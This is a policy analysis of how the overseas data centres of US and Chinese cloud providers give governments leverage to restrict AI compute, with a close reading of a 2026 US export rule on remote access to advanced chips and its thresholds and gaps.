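# Using the Foreign Operations of US and Chinese Cloud Firms to Enforce Limits on Computing Power

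## Where US and Chinese cloud firms operate abroad, and who has legal power over them

A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing power from its data centres over the internet. The largest are American (Amazon Web Services, or AWS; Microsoft Azure; Google Cloud; Oracle) and Chinese (Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud, Huawei Cloud), and they all run data centres outside their home countries. Many of these data centres hold the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence. Governments now want to ration the computing power of such chips, known as compute, and they can use cloud firms' foreign operations to do so. A government can attach conditions to the chips that a data centre abroad buys, give orders to its own cloud firms about their foreign customers, or blacklist the overseas subsidiaries of a rival country's cloud firms. How well these measures work depends on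 where the data centres are, who runs them, and which governments can claim authority over them.

### Renting chips

A developer that rents compute opens an account with a provider, reserves machines in a chosen location, sends its data and code there, and gets back a trained model without ever possessing the chips. People who debate export controls call this remote access.

Advanced models need data centres with tens of thousands of these chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) says developers often rent them because buying requires a very large sum up front and providers that build at scale get each unit of compute more cheaply. The line between renter and owner is blurred among leading developers, since Google and Meta train models in their own data centres and OpenAI developed in partnership with Microsoft. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules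 to a provider's internal use as to a customer's, because an AI company could otherwise escape oversight by calling its training runs internal.

Chinese developers have a further reason to rent. US export law keeps the best chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, out of China, but it did not stop Chinese companies from using the same chips remotely. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) collects the known cases, all legal under US law as of May 2026. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips held by a Japanese provider. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese customers have already reserved much of the new capacity in that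 region on contracts of five to seven years.

### Two kinds of compute restriction

A compute restriction is a rule that limits who may use large amounts of compute, or for what. One state may impose it on a rival, as the United States does when it withholds chips from China. Several states could instead agree that nobody, including their own companies, will train a model above a certain size without permission. This has been proposed, but no group of states has adopted it.

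A cloud provider can help deny compute to a rival or enforce an agreed limit on training runs, but the two tasks require different information. For the first, the provider must know who the customer is and who owns or controls it, which is the purpose of know-your-customer checks. For the second, it must know what the customer is doing and how much compute the job uses. Heim and colleagues think the second task is feasible. Providers already hold billing records and basic technical data on how their hardware runs, and from these they could probably learn to distinguish a large training run from routine use of a finished model and estimate the run's size. They could not tell what data the customer trains on without looking into its files.

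Customers can also evade the two kinds of rule in different ways, using a shell company to hide who they are or splitting one training run between several data centres to hide its size. A single rental can break one kind of rule without breaking the other. INF Tech's would break a ban on Chinese customers but might not break a limit on large training runs, because 2,300 chips are, on Tan's account, enough to adapt an advanced model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one.

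Countries that host foreign data centres could join an agreement to limit compute and help enforce it. When one great power instead denies compute to another, the host countries have a financial interest but are not parties to the dispute. Heim and colleagues expect any scheme that runs through cloud providers to fail unless many states adopt it, because developers would move their work to wherever the rules are loosest.

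### The map

Providers sell their capacity by region. AWS's *Global infrastructure* describes a region as a physical location with several "availability zones", each made up of one or more data centres with their own power and network connections. Customers see each region as a single option, such as Tokyo, Frankfurt or São Paulo.

AWS reports 39 regions and plans two more, in Saudi Arabia and Chile. Nine are in North America, including two in Canada and one in Mexico, so 33 are outside the United States. AWS's billing list, which omits mainland China and the regions reserved for the US government, includes fourteen in Asia and the Pacific, eight in Europe, three in the Middle East, and one each in South Africa and Brazil. Local partners operate the Beijing and Ningxia regions as a separate system, and AWS's *Regional availability reference* lists them separately.

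Microsoft's *Azure regions list* has 56 entries for the public cloud, 47 of them outside the United States. Eight of those 47 are open only for special purposes such as disaster recovery within one country. The list omits Microsoft's sovereign clouds, which are separate from the public one. Microsoft's *Product Availability by Region* gives a larger figure, "70+", for regions the company has announced. Google Cloud's *Cloud locations* gave a total of 43 regions in June 2026, including those in the United States.

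These totals are a poor guide to AI capacity, because many regions hold only ordinary servers. Google Cloud marks which of its zones offer AI chips. In Asia and the Pacific, Tokyo, Seoul, Mumbai, Delhi, Singapore and Sydney have A3 or A4 machines, which Google builds around Nvidia's high-end chips. Hong Kong has some AI chips but no A3 or A4 machines. Osaka, Bangkok and Melbourne offer no AI chips, and neither does Johannesburg, Google's only region in Africa.

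*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), a census by researchers associated with the Oxford Internet Institute, is the best source for comparing companies. It covers the cloud regions of nine providers with about 70 per cent of the world market: Amazon, Microsoft and Google; Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent; and the European firms Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the census found 225 regions, of which 132 offered AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries. In 24 of these countries the chips were good enough to train models, and in the other nine they were fit only for running finished ones. The United States had 26 of the AI regions and China 22, which leaves 84 elsewhere, including 27 in the European Union. Brazil was the only country in South America with an AI region, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

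The census uses data from the providers' public websites and customer menus, so it is easy to repeat and check. But as OECD's *The geography of AI compute* concedes, this method shows which kinds of chip are present in a region, not how many. A region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. Trends are also hard to measure. A 2023 pilot found 187 regions in 39 economies, but it covered six providers rather than nine, so part of the rise to 225 comes from counting more companies. Both counts exclude Oracle and the many smaller firms that rent out Nvidia chips.

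*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring size. It uses public reports, up to the third quarter of 2024, on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. It identifies who operated each project and weights the projects by investment, as a stand-in for compute. US companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of total investment and 56 per cent of investment in projects described as being for AI. Oracle and the other three American firms are among the companies that appear most often. Huawei and Alibaba are among the most frequent Chinese operators, but outside China, Chinese firms operated only 6 per cent of the projects, with 1 per cent of the investment, and their share of AI investment rounds to zero. Chinese firms were the only identified operators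 in eight countries, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh, and US firms were the only identified operators in 26.

From this the paper derives a striking estimate of American reach. It takes 54 per cent as the share of world capacity that stands in the United States, and adds the US-operated part of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The US government might therefore have some legal power over about three quarters of the world's compute, or 80 per cent for AI data centres. This estimate is uncertain. The 54 per cent comes from a market researcher's count of hyperscale (very large) data centres, not all compute. More than a third of the investment in the dataset had no identifiable operator, and if those projects divide in the same way as the rest, the total rises to about 88 per cent. But China publishes little about its data centres, and a full count of them would lower the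 estimate. The data also predate two years of very heavy building.

The Chinese share of 1 per cent is also unreliable because it counts what Chinese firms operate but not what they rent. The 15,000 chips that Tencent uses in Japan belong to a Japanese provider, so such a dataset would count them as Japanese. Chinese developers therefore depend on foreign data centres far more than the 1 per cent suggests, and other companies own most of the capacity they use there.

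### Owned and leased data centres

Even a provider's own regions may be in buildings it does not own. Google Cloud's *Geography and regions* states that Google's data centres "might be leased from third-party data center providers" and that Google holds leased and owned data centres to the same standard, but it does not give the share of capacity that is leased. Southeast Asia has a fast-growing co-location market, in which landlords supply floor space, power and cooling and tenants bring their own servers.

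One rack of chips in Jakarta can involve a landlord who owns the building, a cloud provider who owns and runs the machines, and a customer who uses them from another country. Each may have a different nationality. The company that runs the machines is usually the most useful one for a government to give orders to, because it can close an account or refuse a job. Richardson and colleagues therefore counted a company as an operator only if it ran the data centre or sold the cloud service, and left out firms that had only financed the project or supplied hardware. A landlord can cut the power, but that stops every customer in the hall at once, and the landlord cannot see what any of them is computing.

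### Three grounds for claiming power

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu separate three questions about a country's control over compute: how much compute is on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that sell the chips. Each question corresponds to a kind of legal power.

Territory is the least disputed ground for legal power. A state may regulate what happens on its soil or has substantial effects there. Most earlier mapping used this ground alone, including *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins), the predecessor of the 2025 census. The host country grants the building permit and the electricity connection, and only it can send inspectors to the site without asking another government.

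International law also lets a state regulate its own nationals abroad, including companies. A foreign data centre often legally belongs to a locally registered subsidiary, so in practice the home government acts on the parent company, which it can fine and whose managers its courts can reach. Richardson and colleagues note that both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Extending this power to compute would go further, because refusing a customer is a greater demand on a company than producing a file. Richardson and colleagues expect that Washington would have to negotiate such claims with the host countries.

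The third ground for US legal power is the chips themselves. Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan, so a data centre in Asia can buy them without any shipment entering the United States. US export regulations still apply, because they cover certain goods made abroad with US technology, even after the goods change hands. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, can refuse a licence for the chips or grant one with conditions on who may use them. Tan points out that BIS has this power over rentals abroad but has historically not used it. He adds that when an American company buys chips for a data centre in Virginia, nothing is exported, so BIS has less power over that data centre's Chinese customers than over those of a data centre in Indonesia.

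This legal basis reaches very far. In every AI project whose chips Richardson and colleagues could identify, those chips were designed in the US. It is also the basis that other governments resent most, because it lets the US government set rules for data centers that are outside the US and that no American company owns.

### One data centre in Malaysia

Suppose that a Chinese cloud provider owns a data centre in Malaysia and has filled it with Nvidia chips. Malaysia has authority because the building stands there, China because the owner is Chinese, and the United States because its export law covers the chips. None of the three claims cancels the others. (If the chips are among the most powerful, the owner would have needed a US licence to get them, because BIS looks at where a buyer has its headquarters as well as where the data centre is. That is probably one reason why Alibaba and ByteDance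 rent.)

The governments' demands may conflict. The US licence might require the operator to report its largest customers, Beijing might order the parent company to keep those names from foreign officials, and Malaysia might insist that the data centre keep serving local businesses whatever the other two decide. The company could not obey all three. Richardson and colleagues stress that having a claim is different from having control. Which claim prevails depends on each government's means of enforcement, the company's willingness to cooperate, and existing agreements between the states. In this case, the means of enforcement are very unequal. Malaysia could shut the data centre down within hours, but doing so would frighten other investors. China could punish the parent company at home. The United States could stop the next delivery of chips and penalise the buyer, but the chips already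 installed would keep running. A fourth government may also get involved if the customers whose data are stored there live in another country.

Changing one fact at a time shows how much depends on the owner and on the chips.

| Data centre in Malaysia | Malaysia's claim | China's claim | US claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese owner, Nvidia chips | Territory | Owner | Chips |
| Chinese owner, Chinese chips | Territory | Owner | Weak: only if the chips were made with US technology |
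| US owner, Nvidia chips | Territory | None over the data centre | Owner and chips |
| Malaysian owner, Nvidia chips, Chinese customer | Territory and owner | Over the customer only | Chips |

AWS and Microsoft each list a region in Malaysia, where the US government can act on two grounds: the American owner and the chips. Locally owned data centres with Chinese customers matter more for the contest over compute, because INF Tech's rental in Indonesia and Tencent's in Japan are both of this kind. There, the US claim rests on the chips alone and lasts only as long as the owner keeps buying them. Tan reports the worry that costly checks on customers could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips. Chinese makers currently have very few chips to spare for export, which protects the American position while the shortage lasts.

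## How a presence abroad gives a government leverage

Suppose the United States wants the Chinese owner of a data centre in Malaysia to stop serving a customer. It can refuse to license the owner's next chips, threaten the owner's other business outside China, or demand to know who rents the machines. These kinds of pressure work differently, and a cloud firm may be exposed to one but not another.

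### Denial, deterrence and visibility

Denial deprives the firm of chips or sites it needs, whether or not it complies. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a government can withhold chips from a user far more easily than data, algorithms or finished models, because chips are physical objects. A host country can also deny the firm a site.

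Deterrence means that the firm could carry on but stops for fear of losing business. Unlike denial, it can therefore affect how a firm uses chips it already has. Whether deterrence works depends on how likely the firm thinks the government is to find out and act, and on how much the firm thinks it could lose.

Visibility means the government learns who uses the compute, and sometimes what they use it for. The US government can use the Cloud Act of 2018 and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to obtain data that US companies hold abroad. CSIS's *An Overview of Global Cloud Competition* says that patterns of use may be valuable to an intelligence service even when the data are encrypted.

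Cutting customers off from American clouds can make them harder to monitor, because they move to places the United States can't watch as easily. Tan gives this as a reason to let Chinese companies go on renting. But he also thinks that they mostly choose data centres in third countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily in the United States. If so, the customers with the most to hide have already left, and the United States would lose less intelligence by denying them compute than Tan's reason for allowing rentals implies.

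The remote-access rule that BIS issued in November 2026 uses all three effects. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre abroad that gives companies based in China, or in other arms-embargoed countries, more than a set amount of compute. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS also expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's checks on who owns its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that operators already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The threat of these restrictions is meant as a deterrent.

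### Weaponized interdependence

In *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out the best-known theory of this kind of power. They argue that global networks for money and information tend to form around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining where everyone else already is. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). The panopticon effect corresponds to visibility, while the chokepoint effect covers both denial, when the state cuts someone off, and deterrence, when it threatens to.

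Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgium-based service that banks use to send each other payment messages. Banks built it in the 1970s to save time and money. It served roughly 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. According to Lawfare, the United States used SWIFT data after the September 2001 attacks to find organisations that funded terrorists, and in 2012 the United States and Europe made SWIFT cut off Iranian banks.

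A government also needs suitable laws and agencies. Farrell and Newman contrast SWIFT with the internet, where the United States could legally spy on foreigners through American companies but had no institution that could order those companies to cut off other countries. Chip rentals abroad were in a similar position before the November 2026 rule, because US agencies could collect information but no general rule required data centres to turn away Chinese customers. Farrell and Newman add that states must act together if they share control of the hubs, and that some markets, such as oil, have no single point of control.

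Critics accept that such power exists but doubt how far it extends. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, complains that commentators now apply the term "weaponized interdependence" to almost anything. He notes that Russia's threats to its neighbours' gas supply have had uneven results, and that fears of China exploiting its hold on medical supplies during the pandemic proved exaggerated. In his view, controlling a hub makes a state more likely to attempt coercion but does not guarantee success. US financial sanctions won no concessions from Iran or Venezuela, although secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign companies for dealing with the target, did work against European allies. If the same pattern holds for compute, the United States will find it easier to influence a Japanese or Malaysian data-centre owner than a Chinese one.

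Sanctions may still have worked even if they won no concessions. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) cites the political scientist David Baldwin for the view that targets almost never comply fully, and that the fair comparison is with what would have happened without the sanctions. A compute restriction that halves the size of a rival's training runs may be worth having even if the rival never agrees to it.

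Another objection, made in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025), is that other countries can now choose between American and Chinese clouds. The paper maps the data centres of the three largest providers from each country as of October 2023 and tests what predicts their locations. Countries that import more from the United States or China also host more of that power's cloud infrastructure. Countries with a history of conflict with one of the two are much less likely to host its providers, even after allowing for the effect of conflict on trade. The paper concludes that host governments' own choices matter more than pressure from the great powers. The association alone doesn't prove this, since an American provider might avoid a country that has a history of conflict with the United States. Still, a host that dislikes American conditions may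 be able to let Alibaba build data centres instead.

There is less choice among chips than among cloud providers because American designs dominate the chip market, so the single-hub model fits chips better than clouds. The United States therefore has a firmer basis for denial than for deterrence.

### A simple model of compliance

A small model shows when a threat is likely to change what a cloud firm does. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose that a firm sells a service that a foreign government has forbidden, such as renting chips to a blacklisted developer, and let

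- p be the chance that the government catches and punishes the firm;
- L be the foreign profit and assets that the firm would then lose;
- B be the value of the service to the firm;
- H be the cost that its home government would impose on it for complying.

If the firm carries on, it can expect a result of B − p × L. If it stops, its result is −H. It therefore stops when −H is greater than B − p × L, or

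p × L > B + H

Suppose a firm gains $100 million (B) by breaking a foreign government's limit on computing power, and has a 30% chance (p) of a punishment that would cost it $500 million (L). The expected punishment is $150 million, so the firm stops if it faces no penalty at home. If its home government would impose a $100 million penalty for obeying a foreign power, stopping would cost the firm $200 million, so it continues. Any home penalty above $50 million would reverse the decision to stop.

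| Case | p × L | B + H | Does the firm stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty at home | $150m | $100m | Yes |
| Home penalty of $100m | $150m | $200m | No |
| Home penalty of $100m, p rises to 0.5 | $250m | $200m | Yes |
| Home penalty of $100m, L rises to $1bn | $300m | $200m | Yes |
| No foreign business, no home penalty | 0 | $100m | No |

Better visibility raises p only if the government acts on what it learns. If it never punishes anyone, p is close to zero.

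The government can raise L by threatening more of the firm's business at once. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) trace a dominant country's power to its ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships. For Alibaba, that could mean threatening its online shops as well as its data centres, though this does not establish how much foreign revenue is at risk.

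When L is zero, the government has nothing to threaten, and raising p won't help. Denial can still work, because a cloud firm with no foreign business may still need imported chips.

The model assumes that a firm maximizes expected profit, but real managers may fear prison more than a fine. It also assumes that the firm knows H, when the firm may have to guess how strongly its home government will react.

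### How use can weaken the leverage

A firm that expects pressure can reduce L by selling its foreign units. With no penalty at home, deterrence fails once L drops below about $333 million, because 0.3 × $333 million is roughly $100 million. But a hurried sale usually brings a poor price. If the firm sells everything abroad and brings the money home, it keeps B but loses the buyer's discount. Leaving is then better than complying only if the discount is smaller than B ÷ L, which here is 20 per cent.

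A government can reduce its own leverage by forcing a sale. Drezner recalls that the US committee that reviews foreign investments made the Chinese owners of the dating app Grindr sell it. The sale addressed the worry about Americans' personal data but left the owners with less to lose in the United States.

Hiding a customer behind a shell company or a virtual private network lowers p instead. The November rule counters this by classifying customers according to where their ultimate parent company has its headquarters, and by covering access through intermediaries. This should catch an ordinary subsidiary in Singapore, but it will be less effective against a company whose real owner isn't listed in any register.

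Denying a country a product fails if the country can buy it elsewhere. Farrell and Newman think that the US decision to cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, from its suppliers led Beijing to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. They expect states to stay in a network only while they gain more than they lose by it, so each use of a chokepoint makes leaving more attractive. Targets can also act before a chokepoint is used, and Drezner says that many attempts at coercion have failed because the targets saw them coming and prepared.

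Carrying out a threat can also make future threats more believable. Suppose the United States punishes one provider and the others move some assets home, so that L falls from $500 million to $400 million. If they also raise their estimate of the chance of punishment from 0.3 to 0.5, the expected punishment still rises from $150 million to $200 million. But if punishment bankrupts a firm, the government can no longer influence it, because the firm has nothing left to lose. Drezner notes that US measures threatened to bankrupt ZTE, which Washington had neither expected nor intended.

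### Acting early or waiting

These effects bear on an argument against cloud controls that Tan sets out in his article for the Carnegie Endowment. He writes that the US administration "can pull this lever only once". If it restricts rentals too soon, the argument goes, it gains little, gives up leverage it may need when Chinese AI becomes more threatening, and drives Beijing to make its own chips faster.

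Taken literally, the claim is too strong. In 2025 the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries majority-owned by restricted Chinese companies, and China responded with sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. The two sides then suspended both measures for a year. Governments can evidently impose such restrictions, lift them and keep them as threats. Drezner says that China weakened its coercive power in the long run when it withheld rare earths from Japan in 2010, but the 2025 episode shows that it still had considerable power fifteen years later. Tan puts China's share of world magnet production at 93 per cent.

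Cloud controls can also vary in strictness. The November rule applies above a threshold equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate that The Vanguard USA cites. It exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies run. BIS could later lower the threshold or narrow the exemption, or do the reverse in exchange for a concession. But it cannot easily restore China's dependence on American technology once Chinese companies have paid to replace it.

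The case for acting early is that this dependence is shrinking anyway. Tan reports that Beijing is making its technology companies use more Chinese chips and may restrict imports itself. Meanwhile, renters are training models that no later rule can take back. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, made the broader argument in a 2022 speech quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production Of Advanced Computing And Semiconductor Capabilities In China*. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but in chips it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible".

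Whether the United States should use its leverage now or wait depends on how much faster dependence shrinks when the leverage is used. Suppose that leverage declines by 20 per cent a year if unused and by 35 per cent a year if used. After three years, 51 per cent of the original leverage would remain if unused and 27 per cent if used. Waiting would therefore preserve about a quarter of the original leverage, but it would also allow three years of unrestricted rentals. If the two rates were nearly equal, waiting would preserve almost no additional leverage.

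The argument for acting early seems stronger for denial than for deterrence. Denial will hurt less once the shortage of Chinese chips ends. A threat against a firm's foreign business does not weaken in the same way as long as that business keeps growing and the firm still believes the threat.

### Enforcing a limit that both powers accept

The calculation changes if the United States and China have both accepted the limit, such as a cap on the size of training runs. Beijing then has no reason to punish a Chinese provider for refusing a forbidden job, so H falls to zero. It may also punish the provider for accepting one. If q is the chance of punishment at home and D the resulting loss, the firm stops when

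p × L + q × D > B

With q = 0.3 and D = $2 billion, the home government adds $600 million to the expected punishment, which is enough to deter a firm from taking a job worth $100 million even if the firm has no foreign business.

This all assumes that Beijing enforces what it has signed. If it ignores violations, q is zero, and if it privately tells its providers to accept certain jobs, H is positive again. Pressure through foreign operations then becomes a partial safeguard against Chinese cheating, with the same limits as before. China would have a similar but weaker safeguard against American cheating, because it can threaten only what US cloud firms have in China or in countries willing to help it.

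A coalition that included the host countries could do more than the United States or China alone, because its members could inspect the sites and shut down a forbidden run. Drezner lists four conditions that make ordinary sanctions more likely to work: clear demands, support from several states, no outside power ready to rescue the target, and little expectation of future conflict. An agreed limit could meet the first two, and it would help with the third because the countries most likely to rescue a target would have signed it. It would not remove expectations of conflict. If Washington kept denying compute to all Chinese customers while also enforcing the shared limit, Beijing might suspect that enforcement was a cover for denial and start protecting its firms again.

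The stronger power would also have the most say over the terms. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) cites the political scientist Stephen Krasner's point that a dominant state can bring about a deal that benefits everyone and still pick the version closest to what it wants, as long as the others end up better off than if they had refused. For instance, a cap at the size of today's largest training runs would tend to preserve whatever lead American developers have, so Beijing would accept it only if it feared larger models more than it minded staying behind.

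Wide compliance also makes cheating more profitable. When most providers refuse a forbidden job, those still willing to run it can charge more, which raises B. For the Chinese provider with no foreign business, the job would have to be worth more than $600 million to justify the risk.

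## Licence conditions on chips in overseas data centres

If a Malaysian company wants to rent a large cluster of Nvidia chips to a Chinese AI developer, whoever sells it the chips must first get a licence from the US government. The BIS rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" has required this since 19 November 2026. Chip licences used to depend on where a chip was going and which company would receive it. They now also depend on who will use the chip over a network.

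### How renting escaped the chip controls

For years BIS held that renting out a computer is a service, not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Exporting means sending someone goods, software or technology, and a customer who uploads data to a distant computer and gets results back receives none of these. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

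The opinion mattered little for AI until October 2022, when BIS restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the restrictions by requiring a licence to ship such chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. That stopped Chinese companies from buying chips for their own data centres in Malaysia without a licence, but the text did not expressly cover renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand for the best chips then fell sharply in China and rose in neighbouring countries, with Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbing into the top ten importers. Smugglers probably took some of the chips on to China, but renting offered the same computing power and appeared to be lawful. Some Chinese firms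 had started renting early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* mentions iFlytek, a blacklisted AI company that rented time on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, through cloud providers and other intermediaries.

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published a much broader scheme, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different allowances for different tiers of countries. It also controlled the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of some advanced models. These controls affected the renting of chips abroad, because a Chinese developer that trains a model in Malaysia still has to transfer the weights to China. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration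 announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally abolished most of it.

BIS tried a remote-access condition on a smaller scale in January 2026, when it set terms for licences to sell some chips to China itself. It required buyers to screen their own users and "prevent unauthorized remote access" (Federal Register, 2026).

On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or the cloud. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that the Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic backers. The bill had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November. Unfinished bills lapse when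 a Congress ends, so its supporters have until early January 2027 to pass it, either alone or as part of a larger bill such as the annual defence bill.

### What the rule requires

The core of the rule is a new section, 744.24, of the Export Administration Regulations. A licence is necessary when all of these conditions hold:

- The item is an advanced AI chip, a server or other product containing one, or related software or technology.
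- Somebody exports it from the United States, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country.
- It is going to a data centre outside the United States.
- That data centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 of aggregate total processing performance (TPP).
- The person making the shipment or transfer knows this. In export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability.

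A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. That group has 22 members, including China (which for this purpose includes Hong Kong), Russia and Iran. The usual licence exceptions do not apply.

BIS decides on applications case by case. This is formally less strict than its policy on shipping the same chips to China, where A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports a presumption of denial for all but certain less powerful ones. A Japanese data centre with a Chinese tenant could therefore get a licence, but it is unclear how often BIS will grant one.

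The licence obligation continues after delivery. If a data centre uses its machines to serve Korean customers and two years later switches to a Chinese one, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its own licence. Whoever holds the hardware must then get that licence, even if they played no part in importing it. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a supplier who ships without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement. The requirement can also apply to chips built into foreign-made servers. American export law normally ignores a small share of US content in a foreign product, but BIS has removed that allowance where someone in the supply chain knows of the forbidden use.

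These provisions give the United States a legal claim on chips that are already installed. Enforcing the claim is harder, because BIS cannot switch the chips off and may not learn that a data centre's tenant has changed.

### The threshold in chips

TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, times the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

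1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832

The newer B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, does about 4,500 trillion, which gives 36,000. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips, so the threshold works out as

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

It takes 334 B200s to exceed the limit. Nvidia also sells B200s in racks of 72, and the fifth rack would exceed it. These counts use TPP estimates from National Law Review, which notes that BIS itself has not said how much hardware the threshold corresponds to.

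INF Tech's rental in Indonesia and Tencent's in Japan are far above it. If all the Blackwell chips that Tan reports in the two deals are B200s, the figures are:

| Rental | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 | 82.8 million | 6.9 |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 | 540 million | 45 |

If the chips were B300s, a later Blackwell model with a TPP of about 54,000, the multiples would be 50% higher. Either way, both rentals would need a licence to continue.

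The threshold is low compared with that of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let a single customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, about 1,700 H100s. The comparison is loose, because the older figure measured chips shipped to a buyer and the new one measures computing power in use by tenants. Still, a limit of 333 B200s is clearly enough for ordinary business software and small research projects, but not for training a leading model. According to Tan, even INF Tech's cluster is far too small for that.

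The threshold limits the speed of computing, though, and does not cap the total amount. A customer with 333 B200s can do in seven months roughly what INF Tech's cluster does in one. The rule also does not distinguish between training a model and running a finished one.

### Linked data centres

The 12 million limit applies to each data centre and counts all its covered customers together. Ten Chinese start-ups with 80 H100s each in one data centre would exceed it, at 12.7 million, although none comes near it alone.

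The reverse case is more worrying for BIS. A single Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres without any of the ten needing a licence. The rule counts "linked data centers" as one, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the link may be digital as well as physical. If the developer combined its ten clusters for one training run, BIS could probably argue that they were linked. If it used them for separate experiments, or to serve a chatbot to users in different countries, the argument would be weak, and no single operator would know about the other nine.

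This kind of splitting is laborious for the largest customers. To replace its 15,000 chips in lots of 333, Tencent would need 46 unconnected data centres that were all willing to deal with it. A start-up that needs 1,000 chips would need only four data centres.

A global cloud provider's regions, by contrast, may well count as one linked network, so the small accounts of Chinese exporters in Frankfurt, Tokyo and São Paulo would be added together. Once the AI chips used by those accounts passed the threshold in total, every new shipment of chips to any of those regions might need a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider putting covered customers on separate machines. It also lists the threshold and the method of adding up sites among the points that companies should raise with BIS, which is taking comments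 until January 2027.

### Which customers count

The parent-company test covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS also worried that companies would rearrange their ownership, so a supplier must find out whether a data centre's customers are under the "direct or indirect ownership or control" of people or companies in China or another covered country. Holland & Knight reads this as going beyond the formal parent, since one company can control another without owning most of it. A start-up that moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore while its Chinese founders keep control would pass a test based only on headquarters but could fail this one.

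The rule also covers work done on a Chinese company's behalf. According to the preamble, access by a non-Chinese customer counts if the customer is training AI models for a covered company, helping to train them, or providing models to one. (The rule's term for AI is "super intelligence".) The first part closes a gap in which a friendly firm in Japan could rent the chips and hand over the trained model. The last part is much wider and, read literally, could cover a French developer that rents chips in Sweden and sells access to its model to a Chinese carmaker. BIS may not intend that, but a data centre operator that wants to be sure of complying now has to ask who its customers' customers are.

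A data centre may give covered companies any amount of computing power if they use it only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content to users, and the supplier files a report with BIS. The definition excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. It also requires that the system be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendations, so a cluster that ranks videos but is also used to train a language model does not qualify.

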